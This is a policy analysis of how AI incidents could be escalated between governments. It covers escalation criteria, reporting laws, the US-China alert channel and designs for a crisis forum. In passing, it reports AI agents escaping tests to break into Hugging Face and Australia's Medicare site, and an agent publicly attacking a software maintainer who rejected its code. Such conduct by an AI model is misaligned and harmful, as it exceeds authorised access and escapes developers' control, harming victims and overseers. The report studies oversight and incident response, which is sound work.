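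Two of the criteria look too broad for a forum of great powers. The fifth step would probably escalate a fatal accident with a self-driving lorry, even if the accident needed no response from abroad. The sixth step has no minimum severity, so, read literally, it would also escalate trivial harm in two countries. A great-power forum could avoid both problems by requiring severe harm, or a serious danger of it, together with a need for help from abroad.

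### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten incidents. They chose incidents to cover four high-risk areas (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and large-scale manipulation and psychological harm), and added newer kinds of case and some that were hard to classify. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the outcome changed.

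Five incidents escalated: the espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered, the sexualised images made with Grok, psychological harm to chatbot users, an influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence, and a network of websites that planted Russian propaganda so that AI models would be trained on it. Two others led to alerts. In one, researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in less than three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens. In the other, an AI agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

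They discarded the other three. One was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, but nobody had confirmed that AI played a role. Another was the Israeli army's reported use of AI to select targets. The last was a school shooting in Canada, where OpenAI had allegedly seen the attacker's violent conversations beforehand and not alerted the authorities. AI might have helped prevent the shooting but did not cause it.

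This is weak evidence that the framework sorts incidents correctly. The same people wrote and applied the criteria, picked the cases and judged the results, and they had no independent set of right answers to compare with. They accept that other assessors might decide differently, and they recommend exercises with outside participants. The two Russian cases also share an entry in the AI Incident Database.

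The paper also contradicts itself in places. According to one passage, the Grok case met the severity criterion once the assessors had added the images together. According to another, the harm never reached Level 4 and the case escalated because it had spread across borders. The framework has no military exclusion, yet the assessors discarded the Israeli case because it was military, even though they thought it would otherwise have been the most severe of the ten. If one team could reach different answers without time pressure, officials from rival governments would probably disagree more under pressure. Exposing these faults made the exercise more useful, because governments would want to find them before an emergency.

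### How rules miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues also compared their criteria with existing laws and identified four design patterns that cause under-detection.

Some rules require a report only after harm is confirmed. A developer can see that somebody has stolen a model's weights but usually cannot see what the thief does with them, so a report made only after a death or injury may come too late to help. One proposal is to escalate without proof of harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its results.

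Other rules assess incidents one at a time. Each Grok image might have seemed a matter for the police or a regulator, but there were millions of them. EU rules for financial firms already combine related computer failures over six months. But combining incidents works only if somebody notices the connection in time. Investigators linked some of the Russian incidents months or years later, after even a 90-day window had closed.

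The third pattern is legal wording that nobody can apply quickly. Under the EU's AI Act, serious incidents include infringements of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. To use this as a trigger, an official would have to know which obligations apply and what would infringe each one. Gomez and colleagues suggest agreeing beforehand on measurable signs that could stand in for the legal test.

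The last pattern is to treat a continuous harm as a single event. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. That harm has no starting date and always crosses borders, so the sixth criterion would either be met permanently or have to be ignored. Bank fraud is also continuous, and banks react when losses rise above an agreed level. Gomez and Machado want governments to set similar baselines for AI. This would be useful work for regulators, but stolen weights are a more pressing concern for a crisis forum because a few hours might matter.

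### The Medicare breach under the criteria

The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics site happened two months after the paper appeared, so it did not shape the criteria. Nobody could have applied them in June, because the flowchart begins when somebody detects an incident, and nobody had yet detected this one. An assessor at OpenAI could have started by 12 August, when the company had an internal record of the breach.

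The first two answers would have been easy, because an AI agent had caused the access and the framework excludes nothing. The third criterion is harder to apply. No weapon or stolen weights were involved, so the answer depends on whether OpenAI could confirm that it was able to correct its agents or shut them down. It could end a training run once it knew about a problem, but it had missed this one for weeks, and in July it had taken 12 days to connect its escaped agents with the attack on Hugging Face. A strict assessor might have escalated the case at this point, while a more lenient one would have replied that the agent had been inside the site for about an hour and had left long ago.

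At the fourth step, the assessor would have had to decide whether to group the breach with the attack on Hugging Face, which began about three weeks later. Gomez and colleagues give the way agents use tools as an example of a shared cause with a 60-day window. Both incidents fit within the window if it starts with the Medicare breach. If it is counted back from OpenAI's email to Australia on 10 September, it reaches only to 12 July, which is after the breach and the middle day of the attack. The criterion does not make clear which date to use.

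If the two incidents count as one, the case involves confirmed harm in both Australia and the United States and escalates at the sixth step. The breach on its own continues past that step. Its known harm was small, and the later discovery that the agent had retrieved credentials would probably not have raised it to Level 4, but it would have given investigators a reason to check what else the agent could have opened.

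The breach was no longer spreading and had no known lasting effects abroad, so the remaining question is whether it was a near miss. A similar failure could clearly happen elsewhere, since Anthropic's models had also broken into real organisations. But the Medicare site held mostly aggregate statistics, so severe harm would have been close only if the agent had got into a different system. Of the available results, an alert seems the most sensible to me, but an assessor could reasonably have discarded the case.

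The same breach could therefore have led to any of the three outcomes. OpenAI had most of the facts that would have determined which one, while Services Australia had almost none of them.

### What developers have to report

Governments can apply criteria like these only if they hear about incidents, and whether they do depends largely on what the law requires developers to report. The main reporting duties apply to the most capable models. The table shows the reporting rules as of December 2026.

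| Rules | Status | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Published July 2025; voluntary | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; other periods for other harms |
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
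| New York, RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | In force from 1 January 2027, with many duties starting in 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The code of practice gives them one way to comply, and those that do not sign it must show that they comply by other means, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

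California's deadline runs from the discovery of a "critical safety incident", according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that term covers only dangers such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The only category that does not require harm is a model deceiving its developer. New York's final law uses the same figures for catastrophic risk, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes a similar law in Illinois.

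The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how much these thresholds matter. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Californian officials said it was not serious enough for mandatory reporting. California, OpenAI's home state, therefore had no right to a report, but OpenAI did notify the EU, even though both companies are American. GovAI adds that the EU's rules do not require an independent outside investigation.

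The US federal government does not require developers to report AI incidents. The Trump administration wants one federal AI law to replace state laws, but until Congress passes one, developers' legal duty is to report to state offices. This would be awkward in a crisis forum, where the federal government would represent the United States. Any report might have gone to California's emergency services office, or there might be none because the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold.

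China's rules require incident reporting and security assessments before many generative AI services reach the public. Official emergency guidelines, updated in September 2025, sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels. Zhang and colleagues think that existing Chinese measures deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, and do less to prevent catastrophes. They define an AI catastrophe as one likely to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They find this threshold consistent with the highest level in China's natural-disaster plan and with California's law. China and the United States might therefore find it easiest to agree on a very high threshold, but a forum would then meet only after much of the harm had happened.

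Australia announced mandatory rules for frontier developers on 10 November, including rapid incident reporting, in response to the Medicare breach. The rules do not apply yet, and *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) expects legislation in early 2027. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

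### Twenty-four hours' notice

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that the United States require frontier developers to notify a government agency of an incident immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment, investigate the system, and require all relevant developers to improve their safety and security. Ortega models the plan on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

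The proposal also has an unusual trigger, based on a "national security case" that the developer would write before releasing a system. The case would be a structured argument, with evidence, that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat, and any later event that weakened one of its claims would count as an incident. For example, if a developer had claimed that its model could not help an ordinary programmer break into a power company, and a test after release showed that it could, the developer would have to report the result even if nobody had attacked anything. Developers would therefore have to report incidents before harm was confirmed, but they would also have a reason to make vague claims that are hard to weaken, so somebody would have to check the cases.

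Under a 24-hour rule, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 13 August at the latest, four weeks before it emailed Services Australia. The rule would not have shortened the earlier delay, before anyone knew about the breach. As written, though, the plan applies only to systems already released to the public, so it would not have covered the Medicare agent, which was in training, or the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were in a test. Ortega says developers could also write national security cases for internal use, and the events of 2026 make that extension look essential.

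### Candour and blame

A duty to report can make companies less candid. If a report may lead to a fine or a lawsuit, managers have a reason to look less closely for incidents, write less down and take longer to decide whether they have found one. California's law makes delay easier because it does not define "discover". Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises company lawyers to define the word for themselves. A cautious lawyer might decide that the company has discovered an incident only when it understands what happened, which could take weeks. OpenAI gave much the same reason for its delay over Medicare.

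Aviation offers a reply to this objection. Gomez and colleagues cite the no-blame principle in Annex 13 to the international convention on civil aviation. Investigators look for the causes of an accident to prevent another, and leave blame and liability to others, so people who know what went wrong have less reason to hide it. AI rules already contain some similar protections. Under the EU code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. New York's reports will be exempt from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), although this makes it harder for outsiders to learn from them.

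No-blame reporting can still be mandatory. Airlines must report accidents, though they could hardly hide a crash anyway. An AI developer might be the only one who knows that its agent entered a foreign website, so a penalty for silence is more necessary for AI but also harder to enforce. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, but a developer must have annual revenue of at least $500 million to count as large, so one fine is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The law's protection for employees who report serious dangers may be more useful, since staff at OpenAI reportedly knew about the agents on the German wiki weeks before the public did.

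Governments can combine the two approaches by punishing late or missing reports and promising not to use a prompt report against the company that sent it. A company would then have good reason to report an incident that its victim was likely to notice, but less reason to report one that nobody else could discover.

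## The channels and forums that exist for AI incidents

An official who decides that an AI incident needs an international response must find an office abroad that will take the report. By December 2026, many international bodies were working on AI safety, but none had published a procedure for the United States and China to handle a fast AI incident together. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for this, but they have said very little about how it will work.

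### How the US-China channel came about

The idea of an emergency line for AI goes back to November 2023, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco. Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Officials met in Geneva the following May, and four people who attended told the newspaper the talks went badly. The Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

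The meeting was also a mismatch, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, because the American team consisted of technical experts and the Chinese team of political and foreign-policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that the teams differed because China saw the talks as one part of steadying the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while the United States saw them as a specialised discussion of national security and technology.

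In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals with its ability to break into computer systems. AI then became one of the main subjects of the Beijing summit in May.

The first round of talks took place in New York on Sunday 20 September. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, had described the planned talks as the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier in charge of trade talks, led the two sides. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents that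 threaten national security, according to the Ukrainian site LB.ua.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the round as part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations. That arrangement at least fixes the 2024 mismatch, since both leaders are senior economic officials who already meet often. But neither runs an office that monitors for computer intrusions at night, so someone else would have to operate the channel.

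### The American and Chinese texts

Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. The White House published the American account, a fact sheet titled *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September. According to its main sentence, which Stan (2026) quotes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the countries established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" (super intelligence). They also agreed on a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents.

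The Chinese foreign ministry used almost the same words, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The ministry announced an agreement to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

| Point | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", which it says both leaders agreed to use | "AI" |
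| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The dispute over names is harmless as long as officials on both sides know that "SI" and "AI" mean the same thing. The lack of a definition of when to use the channel is more serious. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other.

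The governments also disagree about where such talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. He called the bilateral dialogue part of a stable relationship with the United States (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026). A channel for warnings is compatible with both positions because a warning doesn't impose rules on anyone else.

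### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

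EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) adds that each country would promptly alert the other to incidents involving its own models. Bessent did not give a start date or explain how officials would handle an alert. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning.

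By then, American officials had described the threshold in three ways: as a threat to national security in New York on 20 September, as any incident in the fact sheet, and as a serious incident in November. Taken literally, these descriptions cover different cases, though they may be loose phrases for one idea. The breach of Australia's Medicare site, for example, was an incident, but Services Australia rated its impact as low, so it might not have counted as a serious one.

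Because the wording refers to each country's own models, the United States would be expected to send the warning if an American agent broke into a Chinese power company. American officials could do so only if they knew the agent was American. In the Hugging Face attack, the victim noticed the intruder well before the developer recognised its own system. If the victim of a similar attack were Chinese, its government would have no Chinese model to report and would need to ask Washington whether the agent came from the United States. Neither government has said whether the channel will carry questions as well as warnings. Open-weight models make the wording even harder to apply, because criminals in a third country could be running a modified copy of a Chinese model that no Chinese company controls.

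### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Back in Washington, Trump told reporters, "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us".

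This was a change of position, because Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. So far the two countries have agreed only that they would like common rules for their developers. If they did agree on the rules themselves, it would be their first joint decision.

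Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to allow such discussions. He also thinks an AI arms-control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

### An unwritten understanding about military decisions

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed in Shenzhen that people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

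VOA, the American state broadcaster, reported that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Xi's published remark that AI should always remain under human control is consistent with the agreement, but is much more general and does not mention armed forces.

Bessent's two versions also differ in scope. "Any military decisions" could include choosing which drone to send on patrol, while "major military actions" might leave out everything below the start of a war. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments would have to settle which operations are major and how much human participation is enough, and that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A commander who takes a few seconds to approve a computer's list of targets is participating in some sense. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council worries about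 commanders coming to depend on machine recommendations under the pressure of war.

Even a precise agreement of this kind would restrain each side's armed forces but would not give them a way to talk during an incident. The two militaries have older arrangements for that. A working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and naval officers met in Shanghai later that month under the maritime consultation agreement of 1998, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The public accounts of these meetings concern misunderstandings between ships, aircraft and commands but do not mention AI.

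### What the channel still lacks

The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed the date and were preparing the agenda and the list of participants through their trade officials. Abiri (2026), writing in the Chinese business magazine Caixin on 24 November, still described the round as due that month and suggested that it discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Public confirmation that the round took place is hard to find. There is also no public sign that the channel has a staffed desk, an agreed threshold or a first message. This is only weak evidence that it lacks them, because governments sometimes keep quiet about warning lines, as Washington and Moscow did about many uses of their hotline.

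Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a working channel would first require each government to have a domestic system through which its large AI companies report serious incidents. The United States has no such system at the federal level. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report to each other. Finally, they would need to assign technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods if both sides can protect the sensitive information they send.

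Chan would expect a notice when an autonomous agent gets into websites or other internet resources in the other country without permission. He expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

If the Medicare site had been Chinese, Triolo's threshold would have triggered a warning, but Chan's would not. Even a harmless intrusion might be worth reporting early, because the other government could otherwise find the intruder itself and mistake it for a spy. But American developers have found many such cases, so a channel with a low threshold would need rules for batching minor reports.

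Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, divides possible incidents into accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks that use AI. She adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems, or infrastructure of similar importance, should quickly reach both leaders. The channel would therefore need at least two routes, one between technicians for ordinary cases and one directly to the leaders. Technicians would also need permission to use the second route without waiting for a minister's approval.

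Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process" if no agency can evaluate models, set thresholds, balance economic against security interests and authorise the next step. This describes the position in December 2026 well. The two presidents have approved the idea three times in seven months, but officials have yet to announce any of the arrangements that Triolo and Sisson describe.

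A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, similarly complains that the dialogue's agenda and objectives are unclear, which has left the United States to shape many of the proposed topics. It argues that the Hugging Face attack has made regular contact more important. American expectations are also modest. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, believes the September results may be close to the most the relationship can bear. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University, thinks the realistic first step is for each side to explain how it sees the risks.

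Such a conversation would help officials understand a later warning, but it would not give either side access to the other's logs. The governments have announced no arrangements for a joint investigation, decision or shutdown.

### The network of AI safety institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

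The members compare testing methods and run joint exercises. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, institutes in several countries tested the same models on the same tasks and examined why their results differed. After an incident, institutes with this experience could help establish facts, for example by independently checking whether a suspect model's behavior matches the victim's records.

They would need the developer's cooperation to do so. The network also has no published requirement for one institute to warn the others, no joint duty desk and no emergency procedure. Australia's institute heard late about the Medicare breach, so any message it sent the others would also have been late.

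Malaysia used its 2025 chairmanship of ASEAN to establish a regional equivalent, the ASEAN AI Safety Network. Malaysian minister Gobind Singh Deo told a meeting in New Delhi in February 2026 that the region needed permanent institutions that could enforce standards, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). He spoke mainly of fraud, scams and faked images, which most people in the region are far more likely to encounter than an escaped AI agent.

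### The United Nations

The UN has two new bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly assessment of the evidence on AI's non-military risks and benefits. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting open to all 193 member states, held its first session in Geneva in July 2026, with the panel's first report available for discussion. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the session as one of several large AI meetings within about six weeks.

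Neither body has an emergency procedure. The panel could help governments agree in general on how agents escape from tests, which might make a particular case easier to discuss later. But it reports only once a year and cannot establish facts within hours, and a conference of 193 governments is too large and meets too rarely to handle a crisis. American opposition to global governance of AI also makes it unlikely that either body will soon acquire emergency powers.

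The Security Council took up AI on 23 September 2026, when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed its members, the Associated Press reported. The briefing didn't commit the members to anything, but if they wanted to act, they could meet within hours and pass a binding resolution, as they can over a war.

The UN Security Council has no rules specific to AI, no technical staff to examine a developer's logs, and no agreed standard for treating an AI incident as a threat to peace. The United States and China could each veto a decision about an AI agent from their own territory. The Council is probably most useful for an incident that both powers already want to stop, because it could then oblige other governments to help, for instance by shutting down rented computers in their countries.

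### The G7 and the OECD

The G7's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part. The leaders invited executives of frontier AI companies to join them at their June 2026 summit in Évian, France. Meetings like this could help in a long crisis, since the leaders and executives would at least know each other. The G7 has not published a procedure for calling the executives back at short notice.

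In 2023 the G7 produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers through its Hiroshima Process. The OECD collects reports from organisations that follow the code. Its secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, said at the New Delhi meeting that 25 organisations in nine countries had submitted one. Companies use these reports to describe how they manage risk in general, so the reports give investigators useful background but no warning of a particular incident.

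When the moderator asked whether an international incident response centre should be a priority, Cormann said the most important things to build were coordinated transparency and incident reporting. Digital Watch summarises the next stage as more sharing of information about failures and near misses, which might eventually lead to such a centre. The OECD would be a sensible place to collect technical lessons, since it already has the common reporting format and the public incident monitor. As a crisis body, it would have the same weakness as the G7, because China belongs to neither.

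### The European Union

The EU is the only body here that can give orders to a frontier developer. Since August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the European market. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

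These powers cover warning, fact-finding, decision and action, but they apply only to the European market. A withdrawal order keeps European customers from using a model, but it would not have ended a test on OpenAI's own computers in the United States, where the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running. Companies would also hesitate to disobey the US government if it told them to keep a system running.

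For large cyberattacks, the EU has a separate crisis network, EU-CyCLONe, in which the member states' cyber authorities share information and prepare decisions for their governments. The network would presumably be involved if an AI agent broke into hospitals in several European countries, whatever the cause. But it is an arrangement among member states, and the EU has no published procedure for handling a fast AI incident jointly with the United States and China.

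### Chinese and American groups of partners

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. China presented it as a way to share the technology with developing countries and bring national rules closer together. At the same conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). China's published plans for the organisation cover cooperation and development but include no emergency procedure. The organisation could still matter in an incident, because many of its likely members belong to neither the safety-institute network nor the OECD and have nobody else to ask for technical help.

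In November 2026 the United States signed a declaration in San Francisco with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. According to etnet's *美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026) ("The US and nine countries build an AI supply-chain security framework"), its main purpose is to protect the AI supply chain from theft and hostile governments, but the signatories also plan a working group on AI safety and resilience. The Chinese foreign ministry criticised the arrangement as a closed "small circle". The working group may become useful for incidents among friendly countries, though the announcement describes no procedure for them.

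### Where the four functions lie

| Body | United States and China | Warn | Establish facts | Decide | Act | Emergency procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China channel and dialogue | Both | Agreed, with no sign yet of operation | Planned exchange of testing methods | No | No | None published |
| Safety-institute network | US only | No duty | Can test models if developers cooperate | No | No | None published |
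| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Both, as UN members | No | General yearly assessment | No | No | None |
| Security Council | Both, with vetoes | Any member can raise a case | No technical staff | Yes, with binding force | Through member states | General rules, not specific to AI |
| G7 and OECD | US only | No | Voluntary reports and a common format | Political statements only | No | None published |
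| European Union | Neither | Developers report to the AI Office | Can demand records and test models | For its own market | For its own market | Reporting deadlines; a network for cyberattacks |
| China's proposed organisation | China; the US has not joined | No | No | No | No | None published |

The EU has the best access to developers of any of these bodies, but it includes neither of the countries where most frontier developers work. The Security Council includes both and can meet the same day, but it would have little independent knowledge of what had happened. The bilateral channel could connect the two governments that matter most, once each has someone on duty.

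No published rule provides for passing incident reports from one of these bodies to another. For example, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU. If the agents had also been inside a Chinese company's systems, the AI Office would have had no obligation to tell Beijing and no agreed way to do so.

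## How a forum could be organised, tested on one incident

Several groups have published plans for the offices, powers and meetings that the existing bodies lack, but no plan describes a complete crisis forum. Some cover the first hours of an incident and others cover rules for calmer times, so governments would have to combine parts of several. To get a rough idea of whether those parts could work together fast enough, this section applies them to an invented incident in which an AI agent from one power disrupts hospitals in a rival power and in a third state.

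### The published designs

Chatham House has the broadest plan, although it is mainly about how a crisis could produce lasting rules. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that states draft "off-the-shelf" agreements now and adopt them when a crisis makes them politically possible. States would settle each agreement's scope and main duties in advance and divide it into modules, then choose those that fit the crisis. The precedent is the 2016 amendment to the ozone treaty, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases. An American-led draft was ready years before governments adopted the amendment. A draft evidently saves time, but this one shortened a negotiation that took years, so it is little guide to an emergency lasting a few hours.

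Under the plan, governments would give AI safety institutes a formal role in crisis response and fund that role. They would also set up back-channels (private lines between decision-makers), because Wilkinson and colleagues think multilateral talks move too slowly to help during the emergency.

The experts The Future Society brought together in London were more worried that many organisations have untested response plans, and that staff may have forgotten their training or never had any. The Future Society recommends regular drills, and wants developers to show, before they release a high-risk system, that they can respond to an incident. It adds in *AI Security Policy* that "reporting is not response", since the United States has no federal plan for a system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

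Scientists from China and the West made a more ambitious proposal at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Venice in September 2024. They included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for each state to set up an authority that can detect and respond to AI incidents at home. These authorities would then write a global contingency plan and sign emergency-preparedness agreements covering model registration, incident reporting and "tripwires", or warning signs that call for action. An international body would bring the authorities together, and states could make access to their markets depend on compliance. The statement does not explain who would contact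 whom in the first hours of an incident, and no government has to follow it.

*The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, by the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), proposes a body under the G20, with China as a member, that would agree on non-binding standards for national regulators to apply. Companies with enough computing power would vote alongside states. The states would together have twice as many votes as the companies, and a state's share would depend on how many of those companies it hosts. Suppose 20 states and 12 companies took part, with seven of the companies American, four Chinese and one French. If each company had an equal vote, the United States and its companies would hold about 36 per cent of the total, and China and its companies about 20 per cent, which would give China a reason to object. The proposal has no emergency procedure, but members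 would at least know which executives to call.

Two plans from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another American think tank, cover only the United States and China. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing dialogue with a coordinating group and subgroups for technical officials, industry and cybersecurity. Participants would agree on definitions, exchange routine information, set up a notification procedure and review incidents afterwards. The proposal is modelled on the two countries' 1998 maritime consultation agreement. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, describes the notification procedure in more detail.

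In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) observes that developers already publish the conditions under which they would tighten their own safeguards, but don't know what cloud companies, hospitals or governments would do in the same emergency. He proposes that a public authority keep a registry of scenarios and that each organisation file an "if-then" plan stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. An organisation that failed to act as promised could forfeit a bond. The proposal is for a domestic registry, but rival governments could exchange parts of their filings.

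### Four layers

Most of these proposals fit into one of four layers, which are roughly warning, establishing facts, acting and deciding. The slides *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from a workshop at the American standards agency NIST, similarly distinguish between continuous information sharing, formal reports to an authority, and the response itself.

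**Duty desks** send and receive warnings at any hour. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American desk with technical help from the government's AI testing centre, since the department already runs the nuclear risk reduction centre. China's foreign ministry could run the Chinese desk with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator. The desks would exchange routine messages to keep their staff in practice. The existing telephone link between the two defence ministries could not replace them because a call requires 48 hours' notice.

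A third state, outside the bilateral channel, would need another way to receive a warning. A desk could reach it through the networks of computer emergency teams, whose members already deal with computer break-ins. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* lists such networks, including FIRST, which is worldwide, and APCERT, which covers Asia and the Pacific.

**A technical group** establishes what is happening. Brookings recommends frequent contact between specialists in the two governments, without bargaining over concessions, so that they know each other before an emergency. Wilkinson and colleagues propose cross-border rapid-response teams based in the network of AI safety institutes, but they expect allied countries to form them, which would leave China out of the team that most needed its evidence. *The Crowd in the Machine* compares the largest cyberattacks to disasters, which need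 a designated coordinating authority and arrangements for preserving and sharing evidence.

The specialists may also be scarce. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* ("What an AI safety channel should include"), put the American testing centre's annual budget at 15 million dollars. Its British counterpart has almost 90 million, though American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. China has no central body of this kind and divides oversight among several ministries and agencies.

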